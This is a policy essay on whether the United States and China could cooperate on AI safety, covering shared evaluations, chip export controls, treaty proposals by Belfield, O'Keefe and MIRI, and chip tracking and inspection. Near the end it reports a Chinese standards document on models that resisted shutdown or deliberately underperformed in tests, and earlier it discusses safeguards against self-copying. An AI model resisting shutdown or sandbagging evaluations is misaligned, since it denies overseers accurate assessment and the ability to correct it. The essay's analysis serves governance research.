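Evaluations are difficult to share because they rely on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. An institute that shared its best elicitation techniques for a cyber test would therefore be giving its partner a way to get better attacks from the same model. According to the paper, joint tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

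The paper treats evaluations mainly as measurements that are unlikely to advance capabilities directly, which now looks slightly optimistic. In 2026, tests of unreleased models found real weaknesses in encryption, so a shared test can give a rival something it could use even if nobody shares the elicitation technique. This strengthens the paper's case for preferring verification and protocols.

The paper's ratings may also miss what Chinese officials would consider sensitive, because all 22 authors work at Western institutions. The paper assesses risks but doesn't compare benefits. For example, a shared definition of an incident is safe to negotiate, but it wouldn't help either government find out whether a new model can hack into a power station.

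### Sharing a safeguard for nuclear weapons

Helping a rival with safety has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation, for example by requiring a code. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited if Soviet weapons were well secured. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

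That second condition does not always hold. After 2001 the United States considered sharing the technology with Pakistan but decided against it, reportedly because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a secret switch for disabling their warheads, which shows that a state can mistake a genuine offer of help for sabotage.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a reliable way to stop a model from copying or improving itself without human approval. If an American developer found one, the United States would benefit from Chinese developers using it. But some safety techniques also make models more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, made chatbots better behaved and more helpful. The precedent therefore applies most clearly to safeguards that a developer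 can explain simply and that don't improve the model in other ways.

### Obstacles that partial sharing could remove

Leakage is the most obvious reason to exclude a rival. With an ally, the main worry is that somebody will steal or mishandle the material, but a rival's officials might pass it to their army as part of their job. Governments can reduce this risk by sharing less. They can publish a remedy, as the NSA did, or exchange scores alone, though the other side then has to believe the scores.

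A secure evaluation environment could help with that. The developer loads its model's weights into a sealed part of a computer, and the institute loads its test questions. Each side can check what software is running there, but neither can read what the other has loaded, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private.

Both sides would still have to trust the chip that runs the sealed environment. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any, but Beijing might still not accept a sealed environment on American hardware. Washington would presumably have the same concern about a Huawei chip. Rivals could run the same test on both chips, but each side would then have to trust the other's chip with its secrets.

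A rival can still use a test to improve a weapon even if the questions are sealed. If a developer could submit its model a thousand times, it could change the model slightly before each run and keep the changes that raised its score. The model would get better at attacks without the developer seeing a single question. The institute could allow only one or two runs and report only whether the model passed an agreed threshold. The developer would then learn far less from the test, but the other government would also learn little about how dangerous the model is.

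Secrecy law is harder to get around. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, so no official could simply give a Chinese institute a test of whether a model can help design them. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within two days, and forbid anyone to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could lawfully warn an American software company about a flaw in its product, but could not tell the American AI institute. Partial sharing avoids these laws only when the material contains no secrets to begin with, as with most protocols. To share anything else, governments would have to change the rules or declassify the information.

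Partial sharing does least to ease states' fear of revealing their own weaknesses. To estimate what an AI attack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know how the grid works and where it is vulnerable, which few states would tell a rival.

The problem is worse because some of the agencies that would receive such information also carry out attacks. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese security executive who accuses Western countries of turning AI into a weapon. It also cites an expert who says Britain's cyber agency wants to keep its own ability to attack while denying others a deterrent, and repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Western analysts have a similar suspicion about China's reporting rules,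 which may let its intelligence services see a flaw before anyone repairs it. Neither side therefore has much reason to tell the other's intelligence services about a weakness it has not yet fixed.

Researchers can sometimes bypass intelligence agencies by reporting a flaw directly to the company that can fix it. Chinese security researchers have reported flaws to Apple, Google and Microsoft for years, and China's rules still allow it. This works when the flaw is in one company's program, because the company can fix it and send every customer an update. But no single company can fix a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, and repairing it takes thousands of organisations years of work.

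## Could China join the controls it is now subject to?

China is the main target of today's chip controls and a growing supplier of the goods they cover. It refines most of the world's rare earths, Huawei's AI chips are replacing Nvidia's in the Chinese market, and Chinese developers publish open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by a few months. As China produces more, a supplier group that excludes it can withhold less from other countries. For example, if the present suppliers agreed not to sell advanced chips to a country that refused safety inspections, that country might one day buy them from Huawei instead.

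### Reasons to keep China out and to let it in

Opponents of including China worry most about military use. The Chinese army could end up using a chip sold to a Chinese company, and the seller has no good way to find out. Opponents also have little reason to trust a buyer's promises, given past smuggling and the orders that front companies placed with TSMC for Huawei.

They also want to keep the American lead. CNAS (2025), the think tank that estimated how many chips smugglers bring into China, recommends tightening export controls through stronger enforcement and closer work with allies. It favours building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. A government that worries about its partners catching up is unlikely to want to help China do so.

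The argument for letting China join is that no limit on AI will hold without it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more capable AI, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A Chinese company may already need less than six months, since one recent estimate puts the best Chinese open-weight model only three months behind.

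Excluding China makes sense for a government that mainly fears Chinese AI, because exclusion slows China down. The choice is harder for a government that fears dangerous AI no matter who builds it, because exclusion leaves China, the second-largest producer, free to build such systems and to supply others.

### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's proposal is closest to the present controls. An international AI agency would write safety standards and check whether countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, the chip-producing states would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that had passed. A country that failed could change its practices and ask to be assessed again.

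In principle this gives China a way out of the controls, and Belfield offers it as an answer to the charge that the plan is hostile. But it would be hard for China to use. Belfield expects the agency to begin as a group of American allies, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. China would then have to satisfy auditors from a body run by the governments that are restricting it.

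Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a project that would have first, and perhaps exclusive, access to the best chips. China could not join because Belfield considers the risk of theft unacceptable. To reassure China, the project might share edited versions of its risk assessments and admit inspectors. China would learn more about what its rivals were building but would remain behind them.

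### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an arrangement whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undermining the arrangement. The benefits could include subsidised access to models, computing power reserved for running them, or cash. The proposal's name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the benefits of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers.

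Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, who would also review one another, as governments do under the rules against money laundering. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe suggests that the group might at first look like CoCom, with procedures to restrain its more powerful members.

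The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members under O'Keefe's plan, but O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. The plan assumes that members can mostly trust one another to regulate in good faith, and this is the most doubtful condition for China. O'Keefe thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, and warns that governments may regulate national champions or their own projects too leniently. American officials would certainly suspect China of both, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to suspect the United States.

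Another difficulty with generous benefits is that a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. O'Keefe wants the benefits to survive such a defection without helping the defector. That is easier when members use a model on someone else's servers than when they have chips in their own data centres, but China would probably find remote access much less attractive than chips.

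### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In their draft agreement, the United States and China would be founders with equal powers. They would form an executive council, each with a veto, and appoint the head of a technical body that ran the inspections. Russia would get a seat only if both founders agreed.

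The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in total, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to hand over their code and data for examination, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

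Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities open to inspection. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips has a threshold about 47 times higher.

Training limits alone would not work for long, because better methods cut the number of calculations needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's number. After three years, a training run of about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations could match what once took 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Inspectors would look for violations using methods including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

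Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, because both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to each sale. According to Scher and colleagues, the rules differ because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years afterwards.

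They also suggest a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign an agreement led by China. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it regards itself as bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. It could promise to follow the AI agreement in the same way.

| | Belfield | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues |
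|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chip-producing states, using an agency's findings | The members, with American allies at the core | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What China gives | Regulation of its developers, and audits | The same, plus help in restricting non-members | Frontier training, some research, and secrecy about its chips and factories |
| What China gets | A chance to buy the best chips | Chips, software and perhaps other benefits, if admitted | Chips, an equal say, and assurance that American developers have stopped too |
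| How members find cheating | A chip register, audits and remote checks | Inspections, peer review and national intelligence | Resident inspectors, factory monitoring, interviews and intelligence |
| What happens to non-members | They cannot buy the best chips in quantity | They lose chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models, except on the group's terms | They lose chips and tools, and face sanctions or stronger measures if they pursue superintelligence |

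The MIRI draft offers China the most and requires the most of both countries. The draft concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead and that neither government is worried enough to accept the terms. It describes them as an end point that governments could reach in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

### Tracking chips and watching data centres

Any bargain that gives China chips in return for safeguards needs a way to catch cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into tracking new chips, monitoring known sites, and finding unknown ones.

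New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories make them. A register could give each chip a number and record every sale. Ansari expects such registers to need some engineering but no new science. The same is true of software that checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A worldwide system would need several dozen servers and could cost less than $1 million over several years.

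Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover most chips exported to China but none that SMIC makes for Huawei. To count those, inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. They spent years outside each other's former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

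Monitoring what known data centres do is harder than counting them. Inspectors can already visit a site, install cameras and measure its electricity use. To find out what the chips are doing, they could ask the operator to save copies of a model during training, then repeat a few of the training steps and compare the results. Ansari judges that this method still needs research. Sealed environments like those suggested for joint tests already exist on single chips, but they cannot yet cover work spread across many chips, and a frontier model needs thousands.

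Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who remain unsure can always have a site's power cut off. This is a good fallback for an agreement to halt AI development. It is much less useful in a trade of chips for safeguards, because China would accept inspectors in order to run the chips.

A government with chips in its own territory might also tamper with them. Ansari thinks the hardware need not be tamper-proof. A state laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but it could hardly do this to thousands, and inspectors who examined a sample might notice the tampering. A hidden weakness added at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip in a production run.

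### The sites nobody declares

Hidden data centres are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which about 15.7 million have a known owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

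What a hidden site could do depends on where an agreement sets the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The times below are scaled up from that figure, both for their limit and for the 10<sup>27</sup> limit in some other proposals.

| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> | How visible the site is |
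|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Has cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Usually visible from space, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |

Inspectors therefore could not be sure of catching a single violation of the lower limit. One violation would not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues chose a limit well below the level they consider dangerous. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would be much easier to enforce, but it would allow far more powerful models. Lowering the limit to keep up with better training methods would make violations possible at smaller, less visible sites.

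Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies, which is the central problem for a bargain between rivals. Intelligence agencies would presumably do much of that checking, and their governments would be reluctant to show the evidence.

Time is also short. Even if companies began work now, enough chips with built-in meters would not be in use until about 2032 to 2034, and Ansari expects the present suppliers' hold on chip manufacturing to weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

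### Whether chips are still a good enough offer

The incentive Belfield describes was stronger in 2024. The argument then was that a country could not get around the controls by stockpiling chips, because new generations quickly make old ones obsolete, and that China was years if not decades from making its own. But in 2026 Beijing was rationing imports of the H200, turning down some of the chips that a safeguards agreement would offer.

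Rapid obsolescence also makes the offer less attractive to Beijing, because a customer that needs new chips every couple of years depends on the seller's continued goodwill. Chinese officials who remember the restrictions on Huawei will see an agreement that revives this dependence as a trap.

Chipmaking machines and memory would probably tempt China more than processors. Chinese toolmakers are far behind in lithography, so a few EUV machines would help China's chip industry much more than another shipment of Nvidia processors. For the same reason, Washington would be least willing to offer them, and even the MIRI draft lets the United States block their sale. Since China has less need for the goods Washington is more willing to sell, there is little room for a deal based on supply alone.

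An agreement could still offer China limits on American AI in return for joining. If Chinese leaders came to fear that an American company would build an uncontrollable AI, or give the United States a decisive military advantage, inspections in the United States might matter more to them than access to chips. Only the MIRI draft proposes this exchange directly.

### Inspectors on both sides

The history of arms control suggests that both governments would resist inspections at first. Belfield writes that Soviet objections to inspections held up agreements for years, and that the deals of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other means that needed no one's permission. American companies have also objected. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

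AI developers have more to lose from inspections, because an inspector checking whether a training run was legal might have to see its code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data away and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Neither rule would stop an inspector from remembering a useful technique, and the draft would send Chinese engineers who could recognise one into American data centres.

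A supply agreement could begin with limited inspections, in which inspectors check the serial numbers of imported chips in a few civilian data centres without seeing any software. This would do more to address smuggling than to address military use. China might accept such checks on chips it had chosen to import, much as countries accept nuclear inspectors at reactors they have bought. It would be much less likely to open Huawei's production lines to inspectors.

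### American promises of relief

Beijing would also have to trust that the chips would keep coming, even though American export rules have changed often. A week before the AI Diffusion rule was due to take effect, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Trump administration intended to repeal it but had reportedly not made a final decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values staying outside an agreement at 4 and a lasting supply of American chips at 10. If Washington allowed chip sales and later cut them off, the result would be worth −5 to China, because Huawei would have lost customers in the meantime. If *q* is the chance that Washington keeps its promise, joining is worth 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 4 only when *q* is above 60%. A Chinese official looking at Washington's record since 2022 might well estimate a lower chance.

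A treaty would be harder to reverse than an export rule, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and few senators want to be seen approving chip sales to China. Smaller exchanges are easier to trust because neither side would lose much if the other broke its promise. For example, the United States could license a year's supply of chips for one data centre while China admitted inspectors to it, and each could stop if the other did.

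The MIRI draft would deter betrayal in another way. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and either founder could veto its decisions. If Washington held up a delivery to Shanghai, Beijing could hold up one to Texas, so each country would have a good reason to let the other's chips through. But the Chinese government could then delay an American company's data centre, and Congress would almost certainly refuse to give it that power.

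### What Chinese officials say about control and equality

Chinese leaders speak about losing control of AI more openly than many people outside China assume. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. In July 2026 President Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

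MIRI wants a halt and chose the quotations to show that China might agree to one, so they aren't a balanced sample. None of the official statements MIRI collects offers to admit foreign inspectors or to limit the size of China's training runs. A sceptic can say that such warnings commit China to nothing, and that they make it look responsible while its developers keep advancing quickly. Calls for a global framework based on consensus also suit a government that wants more influence over rules now made largely in Washington.

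One of MIRI's examples is a September 2026 technical document from TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI. It described AI's progress as self-accelerating, warned that AI might escape human control, and covered reports of models that resisted being shut down or deliberately did badly in tests. Diplomats were probably not its main audience, so it shows more reliably than a diplomatic statement would that some Chinese officials take the danger seriously. But their concern could lead to stricter rules inside China without making China willing to let foreigners check them.

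China's other long-standing demand is equal treatment, the principle behind its 2023 governance initiative. Belfield's agreement conflicts with that demand because the chip-producing states would decide who qualifies. Belfield accepts that critics may call the agreement unfair for the same reasons they object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. O'Keefe's plan would have the same problem if American allies wrote the rules before China joined.

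The MIRI draft treats China as an equal but gives most other countries less say. Two governments would control the supply of AI chips to everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with China's promises to developing countries in its own organisation, WAICO. This may not stop China from joining, since it has already accepted an unequal arrangement that favoured it, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it is a permitted nuclear power.

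### A first step against non-state groups

The United States and China could begin by agreeing to keep dangerous AI supplies from terrorists and criminal gangs. Neither would have to limit its own development or trust the other with better chips. Nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union and later China, cooperated on similar terms. In 2004 the United States and China also both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

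Each government could require chip sellers and cloud companies to identify customers who want large amounts of computing power. The companies would check the names against a common list and report attempts to split an order among several firms, much as banks report suspicious payments. Ansari rates identity checks as achievable soon and recommends that countries start agreeing on standards for them now. The governments could tell each other about front companies without revealing anything about their own models.

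The United States and China would disagree about some of the names. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for attacks, from one of its terrorism lists. The two governments could start with the Security Council's sanctions lists, which both have approved. China would also have to be sure that Washington was not using the exchange of names to find the companies that smuggle chips to Chinese buyers. American officials would be tempted to do so, so the agreement would probably have to exclude each country's own companies.

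Limits on chips would make it harder for criminal groups to train a powerful model, but few could do so anyway. The limits would do little to stop a group from using an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which needs only about ten H200s, because no practical identity check would flag every customer who rents that many. A serious agreement would have to cover open-weight models too, with both countries testing for dangerous capabilities before a developer releases the weights.

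China would give up more than the United States by doing that, because its developers publish many of their best models and have won foreign users that way. Beijing might still agree to hold back the few models that could help someone make a biological weapon, since an epidemic would threaten China as much as anyone. It would be less likely to accept a limit on models that are good at hacking, because defenders use them too. The step could therefore start with biology, where the two governments' interests are most similar and they would have to give up the fewest products.
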